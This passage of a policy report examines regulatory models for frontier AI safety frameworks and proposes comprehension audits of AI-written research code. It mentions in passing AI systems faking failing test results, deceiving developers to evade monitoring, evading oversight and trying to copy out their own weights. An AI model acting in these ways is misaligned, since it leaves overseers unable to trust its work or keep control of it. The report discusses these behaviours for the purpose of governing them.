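# Frontier AI Safety Frameworks as Enforced Self-Regulation: Who Should Set the Standard for Human Understanding?

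## Rules written by firms and overseen by the state: the basic ideas

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, write their own safety frameworks. Each framework is a published document that sets out the severe risks the developer tests for, the results that trigger action and what the developer will then do. Several laws, including California's Senate Bill 53, now require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. An open question is whether the law should also require them to set targets for how well their staff understand the systems that AI increasingly builds for them, and who should decide whether those targets are high enough.

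No such duty appears to be in force as of December 2026, so the question concerns a proposal. Under the legal form it would use, the state tells firms to write their own rules and then holds them to those rules. Scholars of regulation have argued about the effects of this arrangement since 1982, and most of the terms needed for the AI case come from that argument.

### What a safety framework contains

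METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one that September. In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to write safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

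Most of these documents set capability thresholds. A threshold describes an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need new precautions. One of Anthropic's, for instance, was the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer runs evaluations, which test what the model can do, to find out whether it is getting close to a threshold. If it is, the developer tightens security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and adds measures to keep users from accessing the dangerous capability. OpenAI's framework had two levels. A model that reached "High" needed safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" needed them while the company was still developing it.

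The twelve documents differed more than this outline suggests. All of them included safeguards on release, internal or external oversight, and a procedure for updates. But only nine set capability thresholds, eight stated conditions under which the company would stop developing a model, and seven committed to testing in a way that would not underestimate what the model can do. These counts describe companies' written policies at the end of 2025, and companies revise those policies often. Anthropic, for example, has since moved from version 2.2 of its framework to version 3.0.

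Six of the twelve listed automated AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to design, code and test new AI systems, among the risks they covered. But the thresholds for this risk are based on the model's abilities. A developer could cross one, apply every safeguard in its framework and still have no one on staff who can explain how the newest training code works.

### Why staff understanding became an issue

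That last possibility would have sounded far-fetched a few years ago, when people typed the code themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase before February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Google report shares of 75% or more. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it counts lines and ignores quality. But line counts are a fair measure for the question of understanding, since somebody has to read the lines if people are to know what is in them.

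It is not clear that anyone at frontier AI firms understands the code their models write. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed code changes before they are merged. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they have no idea why.

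Bodkin and colleagues looked for more systematic evidence than anecdotes like these in open-source AI projects, where anyone can see how people review each other's work. They counted the comments that human reviewers left per thousand lines of changed code. By June 2026 the rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for changes without them. This evidence is only suggestive. The share of non-AI changes that received at least one human review stayed at about 80%, and comments per line will fall if changes get longer. The private code of a frontier developer may also get more or less attention than open-source code does.

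On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of its own work. The most widely reported figure is that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development overall, as of August. Claude at least "collaborates" in more than 90% of the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents these numbers as something the public needs while the world considers slowing AI development. None of the measured work counted as fully autonomous, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026).

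The words come from a six-point scale in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), in which the research group Epoch AI tries to list the tasks that make up AI research and rate how far AI has taken over each. Zero means that people do not use AI for the task. Three, "collaborates", means that AI does large chunks under close human direction, while the human makes the decisions and combines the pieces. Four, "leads", means that AI completes most of the task from start to finish after a high-level request, while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Five is autonomous. Epoch AI's researchers called their ratings "quite subjective", and Anthropic applied the scale to itself, so the 26% is best read as a rough indication.

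The definition of "leads" matters more here than the number. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a human supervises and approves, but the definition does not require that human to understand the work. A researcher might ask for a faster training method, look at the resulting score, ask for another attempt and then accept it. That researcher has supervised, corrected and approved, but the measure does not assess whether they could say why the method works or what it does when the data are unusual.

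METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside check on how much AI is speeding up AI development. METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the researchers include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It seems fairly certain that progress has sped up, but not by how much.

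Bodkin and colleagues give two reasons why it matters if people approve work they do not understand. First, AI systems sometimes cut corners, for instance by leaving an implementation incomplete or faking the result of a failing test, and people who do not know what the output contains are less likely to notice. Second, a flaw in research code can carry over into a trained model, where the developer may be unable to detect it and would have to retrain the model to remove it. They propose the comprehension audit, an oral examination in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research must explain it to independent auditors. The audit is one way to check whether a developer has met an understanding target, which is a required level of human understanding of AI-built work. The state, the developer or some combination of the two could set this target, and Braithwaite was the first to work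 out such a combination in detail.

### Enforced self-regulation, step by step

In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, John Braithwaite (1982) proposed that the state should make companies write their own rules and then treat those rules as law. Braithwaite, a criminologist at the Australian Institute of Criminology, wanted a better way to control corporate crime. Governments could not afford enough inspectors, and detailed regulations brought delay, paperwork and cost, and discouraged new techniques. He thought it was naive to simply trust companies to regulate themselves.

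Under enforced self-regulation, the government compels each firm to draft rules that fit its own circumstances, so a self-employed chemicals wholesaler would have a much shorter rulebook than Dow or DuPont. The firm submits its draft to a regulatory agency, which either approves it or sends it back as too lax. Citizens' groups and other interested parties can comment on the draft while the agency has it.

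Braithwaite knew that allowing outsiders to comment takes time. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission took an average of six months to approve a construction permit for a nuclear plant when the applicant was the only party, and 29 months when an outside party had full standing in the proceedings. Such a delay would matter more for AI because AI capabilities grow quickly. Anthropic reports that within two years of March 2024, Claude models went from completing software tasks that take a person four minutes to completing tasks that take twelve hours.

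Once the agency has ratified the rules, the company does most of the enforcing, at its own expense. It must set up an inspection group that is independent of the managers whose work it inspects. Firms too small to afford such a group would keep ordinary government inspectors. Because a manager with a deadline can overrule an internal inspector, Braithwaite proposed that the group's director be required to tell the agency whenever management overrules the group, and that failing to do so be a crime. He mentioned softer versions, in which the group reports to the board or to a committee of outside directors, but thought the criminal duty was the strongest. A company that regularly ignored its own inspectors would draw special attention from the agency.

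Government inspectors check whether each company's internal compliance group is independent, efficient and tough, instead of checking every workplace themselves. Braithwaite wanted them to look especially at how many violators each company had disciplined and how severely, from a suspended bonus to dismissal or referral for prosecution.

A company that breaks its ratified rules commits an offence, just as if a legislature had written them. This separates the model from a voluntary code. Braithwaite admitted that it might sound radical, but he thought it less so because the legislature would set minimum standards and the agency could not ratify rules that fell short of them. Such a minimum is called a baseline standard.

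A legislature can set a meaningful baseline standard without writing the whole rulebook itself. Braithwaite used the example of American coal mines, where 0.75 of every thousand underground workers died on the job in 1974, compared with 0.19 in Britain. Congress could tell the mine safety agency to approve only rules that would provide more safety than the existing statute guaranteed. It could forbid the agency to accept the current state of the art as good enough. It could order the agency to use its approvals to halve deaths and injuries by a given year. It could also base the standard on the best performers. Five of the twenty largest coal producers had fewer than six lost-workday injuries per 200,000 hours worked, while one large company had 21, so Congress might instruct the agency to approve only rules that it expected to bring a firm's rate below six. Other industries might need a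 different kind of minimum, such as a level of ecological damage that the law never tolerates.

All of the coal examples rely on things a mine inspector can count, such as deaths and lost workdays. Statistics on these existed before anyone proposed basing a standard on them. No such statistics exist for how well staff understand AI-built systems, so a legislature that wanted to copy the coal example would first have to decide what to count.

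Braithwaite wanted rules above the minimum to vary from firm to firm. He borrowed an argument from the economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser. A firm deciding whether to comply compares the cost of meeting a standard with the expected penalty for breaking it, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Tightening the standard raises the cost of compliance steeply but barely changes the expected penalty. Firms that still comply do better, but others stop complying, and past some point the overall results get worse. That point differs by type of firm, so an agency that approves rules one firm at a time can ask more of those that can comply cheaply.

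Braithwaite's longest illustration is accounting, and it applies fairly well to AI. Most countries required companies to report "true and fair" accounts. Prosecutors could do little with the phrase, because every accountant had a different idea of what it meant and a company in trouble could always find an eminent one to defend its practice. A single detailed code would have been no better, since banks, manufacturers and corner shops keep accounts for different purposes. Under Braithwaite's scheme, each company would write its own accounting rules, the agency would ratify them, investors could read them, and any departure from them would by definition be an unacceptable practice. A statute requiring AI researchers to have an "adequate understanding" of their systems would have the same problem as "true and fair". A developer's own ratified rule, specifying who must be able to explain what,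 would give prosecutors a definite standard to enforce. But it would also let the developer make the first proposal about how much to require of itself, so whether the scheme is worthwhile depends largely on how good the agency is at rejecting inadequate drafts.

### Responsive regulation and the enforcement pyramid

Braithwaite's 1982 article left open how a regulator should deal from day to day with a firm that falls short. He addressed that problem ten years later with the American legal scholar Ian Ayres in *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992). They argued that a regulator should adapt its approach to the industry's structure, the firms' motives and, above all, the firms' behaviour. The term "responsive regulation" is now especially associated with one part of this approach, in which the regulator starts with persuasion and escalates to heavier sanctions if a firm does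 not cooperate.

Ayres and Braithwaite drew on game theory to recommend tit-for-tat, a strategy they described as "provokable but forgiving". The regulator cooperates for as long as the firm does, punishes when the firm takes advantage, and cooperates again once the firm reforms. They reasoned that a regulator that only persuades gives a cynical firm no reason to comply, while one that only punishes wastes the goodwill of firms that would have complied anyway.

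The enforcement pyramid arranges a regulator's tools by severity. Mild measures sit at the broad base because the regulator uses them often, and severe ones sit near the tip because it seldom needs them. Scott's *The regulatory state and beyond* gives the example of Ireland's Consumer Protection Act 2007. The regulator begins with education and advice, then issues a warning. The next steps are a compliance notice, a written undertaking by the business to comply, a prohibition order and a fixed payment notice, with criminal prosecution at the top. A business that complies at any level can expect the regulator to return to milder measures.

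Ayres and Braithwaite also claimed that the more severe the sanction at the top of the pyramid, the less often the regulator will have to use it, since firms that can see it will settle lower down. Scott adds the qualification that a regulator able only to issue warnings or revoke licences has a "broken pyramid". Firms know that no regulator will revoke a licence over a moderate breach, so the threat does not deter them in most of the cases that arise. Much of the pyramid's effect therefore depends on the sanctions in the middle.

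The scheme also assumes that the regulator can tell what sort of firm it is dealing with. Scott uses a 1984 classification by Kagan and Scholz, which separates firms that want to obey the law, firms that obey when it is in their interest, and firms that would like to obey but lack the competence. Advice is generally enough for a willing firm, while a calculating one needs a credible threat. On this view, a firm that cannot comply at all should leave the market. Lawyers have objected that a regulator acting this way will treat identical breaches differently, which is hard to reconcile with the rule of law. Scott replies that regulators should publish their enforcement policies and practices, so that firms can at least predict how they will be treated.

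Ayres and Braithwaite wanted agencies to have a second pyramid, made up of whole regulatory strategies. Ordinary self-regulation is near the bottom, rules that the government writes and enforces in detail are further up, and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation is between the two. A state can therefore change who sets a standard over time. It can let firms write their own rules, start ratifying those rules if firms write them badly, and write the rules itself if the firms keep writing them badly.

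### Meta-regulation and management-based regulation

Ayres and Braithwaite called their own approach "metaregulatory theory", and later writers built a field around the term. Christine Parker, an Australian legal scholar, used meta-regulation in *The Open Corporation* (2002) to mean the regulation of self-regulation, in which the state focuses on the systems by which a company controls itself. In a 2010 handbook chapter, *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation*, Cary Coglianese and Evan Mendelson emphasized intention, describing an outside regulator as meta-regulating when it deliberately tries to get firms to develop their own internal responses to a public problem. Both definitions are broad enough to cover Braithwaite's model, where an agency ratifies each rulebook, as well as arrangements under which no official ever reads one.

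Management-based regulation is narrower. The term comes from a 2003 article by Coglianese and David Lazer, which Coglianese and Kagan (2007) reprinted in *Regulation and Regulatory Processes* among new directions in regulatory design. Coglianese and Lazer sorted rules by the stage of a firm's activity to which they apply. A technology standard applies when the firm acts, for example by requiring it to fit a particular filter. A performance standard applies to the outcome, for example by limiting emissions. A management-based rule applies earlier, at the planning stage, and requires the firm to study its own risks and draw up procedures for dealing with them. In food safety, the standard example, a processor must work out where contamination could enter its production line and how to control it at those points, because it knows the line better than any official does.

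The differences are easier to see in a single firm. Suppose a developer has AI agents rewrite part of its training code every week, and a team of thirty people is responsible for the result.

Under a management-based law, the developer would have to study what could go wrong if the team lost track of the code, write a plan to prevent it, follow the plan and keep records. The developer might decide that one engineer will read a tenth of the changes. An inspector could check that the developer had done the analysis and that the engineer was reading a tenth. In the simplest version of such a law, the inspector could not object that a tenth is too little.

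Under enforced self-regulation, the developer would first have to submit its one-tenth rule to an agency, which could reject it. Suppose that after two rounds of drafting and a critical comment from university researchers, the rule requires that for every major change at least one named employee be able to explain the code without help from an AI. The developer's internal inspectors then find a change that nobody can explain and object to the next training run, but the head of research starts it anyway. The chief inspector must report this to the agency, because failing to do so is a crime, and the company faces prosecution for breaking its own rule.

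Both of these laws are meta-regulation, because both work through the developer's own system of control. A much milder law would also qualify if it only offered lower penalties after an accident to developers with a serious internal check on understanding. We therefore learn little from knowing that a country meta-regulates its AI developers unless we also know whether anyone outside the company can reject its proposals.

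Responsive regulation is about how the regulator responds to the developer's conduct, and it could accompany any of the three. If the unexplained change was a first lapse, the regulator would talk to the developer and perhaps send a warning. A second lapse might bring a formal notice, and a third an order to stop the training run until someone on the team could explain the code. If the developer kept submitting weak rules for approval, the regulator would move up the other pyramid and write the rule itself.

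## What present law requires of developers' own frameworks

Some governments already require developers to follow their own frameworks, although no official has to approve the frameworks first. Three American states have passed laws on the subject. The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act and a code of practice. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

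Three states have enacted laws that share most of their wording, but as of December 2026 only California's is in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Its provisions, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not require developers to have a framework until January 2028.

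All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only harm that a model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

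The European threshold is a tenth as high. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), the AI Act's safety duties apply once a company has used 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice sets out how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed it, while Meta declined.

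The White House accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes four layers of protection: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act | EU AI Act and Code | White House accord |
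|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | Code August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | Signed September 2026 |
| Who writes the framework | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, following the Code if it signed | Each company runs its own controls |
| Who approves it | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody in advance; the Commission assesses the Code itself and the methods of non-signatories | Nobody |
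| Minimum content | Ten topics | The same ten, "in detail" | The same ten | Four risks, a minimum security goal, standards for testing | Four layers of protection |
| Penalty for breaking one's own framework | Up to $1m per violation | Up to $1m, then up to $3m | Up to $1m, then up to $3m | No separate penalty; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m for breaking the Act | None |
| How the developer may amend it | Alone, publishing the change and its reasons within 30 days | As in California | As in California | Alone, sending the new version to the EU's AI Office | No legal limit |
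| Who inspects | No inspectorate; the Attorney General can sue | As in California, with a new state office to run the law | Private auditor every year | AI Office and outside evaluators | Auditors the company hires |
| What the developer must report | Safety incidents within 15 days; internal-use risks every three months | Incidents within 72 hours; internal-use risks every three months | As in New York | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | No legal duty |

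### Nobody has to approve the framework

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. California, New York and Illinois gave no agency the power to send back a weak framework. Outsiders can read and criticise the framework only after the developer has finished it. Braithwaite wanted citizens' groups to comment on a draft while the agency could still insist on changes.

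In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the quality of the developer's framework does not affect whether the filing is valid. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

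The same office could take on a larger role. The New York State Senate gave it power to make rules to implement the act, and specifically allowed it to consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. From 2028 it must also publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the law. If it compared all the frameworks, it could at least tell the legislature which ones lack substance. It is less clear whether its general rulemaking power would let it dictate what a framework contains, and a developer would probably challenge any attempt to do so.

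In Europe, officials approve a general code rather than each company's own rulebook. The European Commission assesses whether the Code is an adequate way to comply with the Act, and each signatory then writes a framework to fit the Code. A company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way to comply. In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission suggests that the company might compare its measures with the Code's, point by point, and warns that it may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

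This puts Meta closer to Braithwaite's model than the companies that signed are, because officials have to judge an approach that Meta devised for itself. But they judge it against the Act's general duties, and Meta does not need their consent before it starts. Their acceptance also does not turn Meta's document into law, whereas ratification would under Braithwaite's scheme.

### The laws fix topics more than levels of safety

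The ten topics in SB 53 cover most of what a sensible framework would contain. A developer must describe how it uses outside standards and industry best practice, sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, and reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover outside assessments, updates to the framework itself, security for model weights, safety incidents, internal governance, and the risks of internal use.

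For each topic, though, the developer only has to describe its approach. The California Legislature required capability thresholds but did not specify how dangerous a model may become before it crosses one. It also required developers to describe how they use third parties, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that this is a self-described policy commitment and does not oblige anyone to hire an auditor. A developer that covered all ten topics with undemanding rules would probably meet the duty to publish.

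That is a weaker minimum than the ones Braithwaite had in mind. The state laws contain nothing like the ceiling on injuries in his coal example. New York's requirement to describe each topic "in detail" makes a vague framework harder to defend, but a detailed account of a lax procedure would still satisfy it.

The European Code sets a few minimums. Kodama and Chen explain that each signatory defines its own security goal, stating which kinds of attacker it will keep away from its models, but the goal must cover at least outside attackers who do not work for a state, and insiders, including a model trying to copy itself out. The company must then take measures adequate to meet that goal. The Code also recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release, and generally expects developers to bring in independent evaluators unless the new model is similar to,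 or safer than, one already assessed.

The security goal is the closest thing in present law to the arrangement this report is about. A developer sets its own target, which cannot fall below a minimum set in a public document, and must then meet that target. A target for staff understanding could have the same structure, but the minimum would be hard to write. Security specialists already sort attackers by skill and resources, while there is no comparable scale for how well an engineer understands a training run.

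### Penalties apply to rules that developers can change

The state laws come closest to Braithwaite's proposal in penalizing developers that break their own rules. Under SB 53, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" owes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law uses nearly the same words but raises the ceiling to $3 million for later violations. The Illinois act requires developers to comply with their frameworks, and Latham & Watkins reports the same ceilings as New York's. Braithwaite wanted such breaches to be criminal offences, but the state penalties are civil, and only each state's attorney general can sue for them.

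The sums are small for companies of this size. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer first counts as large. It was cut from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill's late amendments. In the EU, Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million. But the Commission has to show that the company broke the Act or obstructed its inquiries, and a breach of the company's own framework is at most evidence of that.

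The penalty an American developer faces also depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 leaves open. Suppose a framework promised that a named engineer would be able to explain every major change to the training code, and the developer let forty such changes through without such an engineer. An attorney general could argue that these were forty violations, with penalties of up to $40 million. The developer would reply that it had made a single mistake in its process, with a maximum penalty of $1 million.

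Either way, the developer would have been safer with a looser promise. Had it written that it "seeks to maintain appropriate human understanding", the attorney general would have struggled to prove any violation. Braithwaite's agency could refuse to ratify a sentence like that. Without such an agency, a law that penalises departures from the text gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to remove anything specific enough for the company to violate. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework. This discourages exaggerated claims, but a framework can be modest and vague without being false.

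The developer can also change its framework without anyone's permission. All three states require it to review the framework every year and, when it makes a material change, to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification. The wording could be read to let a developer change a rule, act under the new version the next day, and publish the change and the reason four weeks later. A court might hold that the previously published version still applied in the meantime, but SB 53 does not settle the point.

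Frameworks soon go out of date, and a developer that finds its tests no longer detect a dangerous ability should not have to wait months for an agency's approval before adopting better ones. But the state laws also let developers weaken their frameworks just as fast as they can strengthen them. A legislature could instead have let developers tighten a rule at once and required approval to loosen it.

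### Inspection is where the laws differ most

California has no inspectors for frontier AI. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. Developers also send the office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

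According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The final act does not require them. The late amendments also replaced public disclosure of developers' assessments of internal-use models with confidential summaries to the state, so outsiders cannot use these assessments to check a framework.

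Illinois restored the audit and brought it forward to 2028. Each year a large developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance with the act's main section, which includes the duty to follow its own framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The auditor must report any material departures from the requirements, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out those controls. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

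The assessment of internal controls resembles the job Braithwaite gave to government inspectors, who were to check whether a company's own compliance group was independent and tough. In Illinois, a private firm does the assessment and the developer pays for it. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors tend to lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence. The auditor checks whether the developer complied, so it has no violation to report when a developer follows a lax rule.

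New York may follow. In May 2026 Senator Gounardes, who had introduced the final RAISE text, proposed a bill for third-party verification of developers' compliance. Smith Moses (2026) lists the bill as referred to committee.

In the EU, the Commission can request information and access to models for evaluation. Signatories of the Code must keep their risk staff independent and give them adequate resources. The Code requires a report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Each report must include a root cause analysis. A developer whose engineers could not explain their own training code would struggle to produce one, but the report is due only after the harm has happened.

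None of the five arrangements makes it a crime for the head of the compliance group to stay silent when managers overrule their inspectors, as Braithwaite proposed. California instead bars developers from punishing staff who handle the risk of safety incidents if they report, on reasonable grounds, a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. Developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. Kodama and Chen add that general labour law protects other California employees who report a breach of statute. Illinois has similar protections, but the RAISE Act has none. These protections depend on someone deciding to take the risk of reporting, whereas under Braithwaite's proposal silence would have been the greater risk for the head of compliance.

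### How much of Braithwaite's model exists

The American statutes require a developer to write its own rules and punish it for breaking them, but they do not require prior approval of those rules. Calling the statutes half of enforced self-regulation is a little generous, because approval in Braithwaite's scheme is also when the agency applies the baseline standard, outsiders comment, and vague rules become precise enough for a prosecutor to use. The statutes therefore leave the quality of the rules largely to the developer.

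SB 53 and the RAISE Act are better described as meta-regulation, and more precisely as management-based regulation with an added penalty clause. They require a developer to analyse its risks, plan for them and follow the plan. Because of the penalty clause, the state can enforce any demanding rule that a developer writes for itself. The Illinois act belongs in the same category, but its audits will make breaches easier to find. If New York's office gained the power to reject frameworks, the RAISE Act would become enforced self-regulation in close to the original sense.

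The European system is also meta-regulation, with a more demanding public minimum and much larger fines. The main difference from Braithwaite's proposal is that the Commission endorses one code for the whole industry, while he wanted an agency to tailor rules to each firm. A single code takes less of officials' time, but it loses the main advantage he saw in having firms write their own rules, which was that an agency could require more of those able to comply cheaply.

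Whether the White House accord counts depends on the definition. It fits Coglianese and Mendelson's, since the government deliberately tried to get companies to develop internal controls. But the accord imposes no legal duty, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". In practice it is self-regulation encouraged by the government, at least until Congress legislates.

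A federal law could also displace some state rules. California and New York let their agencies accept an equivalent federal standard in place of the state's incident reporting rules. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, provided the standard also required independent audits. A purely voluntary accord would presumably not meet that condition.

### Internal use is covered, but staff understanding is not

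All three state laws cover developers' in-house use of models. A framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and the laws define a frontier model by computing power, so an unreleased model counts. Whether the AI Act covers in-house use is less certain. Kodama and Chen quote its definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer might argue that a model it kept in-house to write training code falls entirely outside the Act.

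Automated AI research is one kind of internal use, but none of the state laws mentions it. An appendix to the Code does list the ability to automate AI research and development among the capabilities a developer should consider when identifying sources of risk. That entry does not require the people who approve the model's work to understand that work.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human understanding, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Companies must design these systems so that people, in this case recruiters, can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 14 does not require an engineer at a frontier developer who approves AI-written training code to understand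 that code, because the engineer is building a model, not overseeing a high-risk system in use. Article 4, as adopted in 2024, required companies to take measures to ensure that staff who operate and use AI systems have enough "AI literacy", but someone could be highly AI-literate and still be unable to explain last week's changes to the training code.

Suppose the team of thirty from the earlier example works for a developer in California. Its AI agents make a major change to the training code that nobody on the team can explain, and the head of research starts the training run anyway. The developer has broken SB 53 only if its framework promised that someone would understand such changes. It has no critical safety incident to report, since nobody has died and no model has deceived anyone. The problem would appear in its next quarterly summary only if the developer had assessed it as a catastrophic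 risk. An engineer outside the risk team who complained to the state might not have whistleblower protection, because there would be no violation to disclose.

If the developer put an understanding target in its framework as part of its plan for managing internal-use risk, California could then enforce that target under existing law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The developer would decide what the target measured and how high to set it. If the target became inconvenient, the developer could lower it and publish its reasons within 30 days.

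## What a target for human understanding would contain

A target for human understanding is still a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues knew of no published scheme that requires a frontier developer to show that the responsible people understand their work before it may continue, so a legislature drafting such a duty would have little to copy. The closest to a finished design is the comprehension audit they proposed in October 2026, which nobody has yet tested in practice.

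Another proposal from the same month would require less. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Under such a rule, a developer might tell the government that AI agents had written nine-tenths of its training code, but it would not have to employ anyone who could explain that code.

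### What people must be able to explain

A comprehension audit examines one "contribution" at a time. Bodkin and colleagues define this as a meaningful unit of research work for which a person or team is accountable, and which changes the organisation's products or beliefs. Examples are a completed experiment with its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to the way the developer trains its models. A contribution can be any size, and might include hundreds of code changes or hundreds of AI agents running at once. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did. If AI agents rewrote the training code for the team of thirty in the earlier example, the rewrite would be the team's contribution even if no employee had written any of the code.

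For each key aspect of the contribution, some responsible person must be able to answer questions about it, but no single employee has to understand the whole. Bodkin and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect that of one person, because AI research is collaborative. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) presents a similar view of science in general. It defines comprehension as people's ability to explain claims, assumptions, methods and limitations, and adds that no one individual holds scientific understanding.

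The rule is lenient in letting a team pass on a point that only one member understands. For example, if only one engineer knows how the code handles corrupted data, the team passes on that point but loses the knowledge when that engineer resigns. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore give people who build on a departed colleague's work a fixed period to show that they understand it, and they suggest two months for important systems.

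Contributors need a deep understanding of the design, how the software behaves, and the process that led to it. They need good familiarity with the key findings and the analysis of results. Their understanding of the model's inner workings and the root causes of its behaviour does not have to go beyond the industry's prevailing understanding of deep learning.

That last exemption makes the audit feasible, since nobody can fully explain why a large neural network behaves as it does. It also excludes much of what worries people about automated AI research. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a researcher at a frontier developer described several milestones in losing track of AI systems. One was "if we can't understand how the model works at all". Another was a model whose feats people could not comprehend even with its best explanation. A team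 could pass every comprehension audit even if its models had reached both milestones.

The exemption also depends on what other companies know, so if researchers across the industry come to understand less about their models, the required level of understanding falls too. A legislature could forbid regulators to accept the current state of the art, as in Braithwaite's coal-mine example, but it would struggle to specify a higher level.

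### How an audit works

Bodkin and colleagues divide the process into six stages: onboarding the auditors, monitoring the developer's work, selecting contributions, conducting audits, responding to the findings, and making strategic updates.

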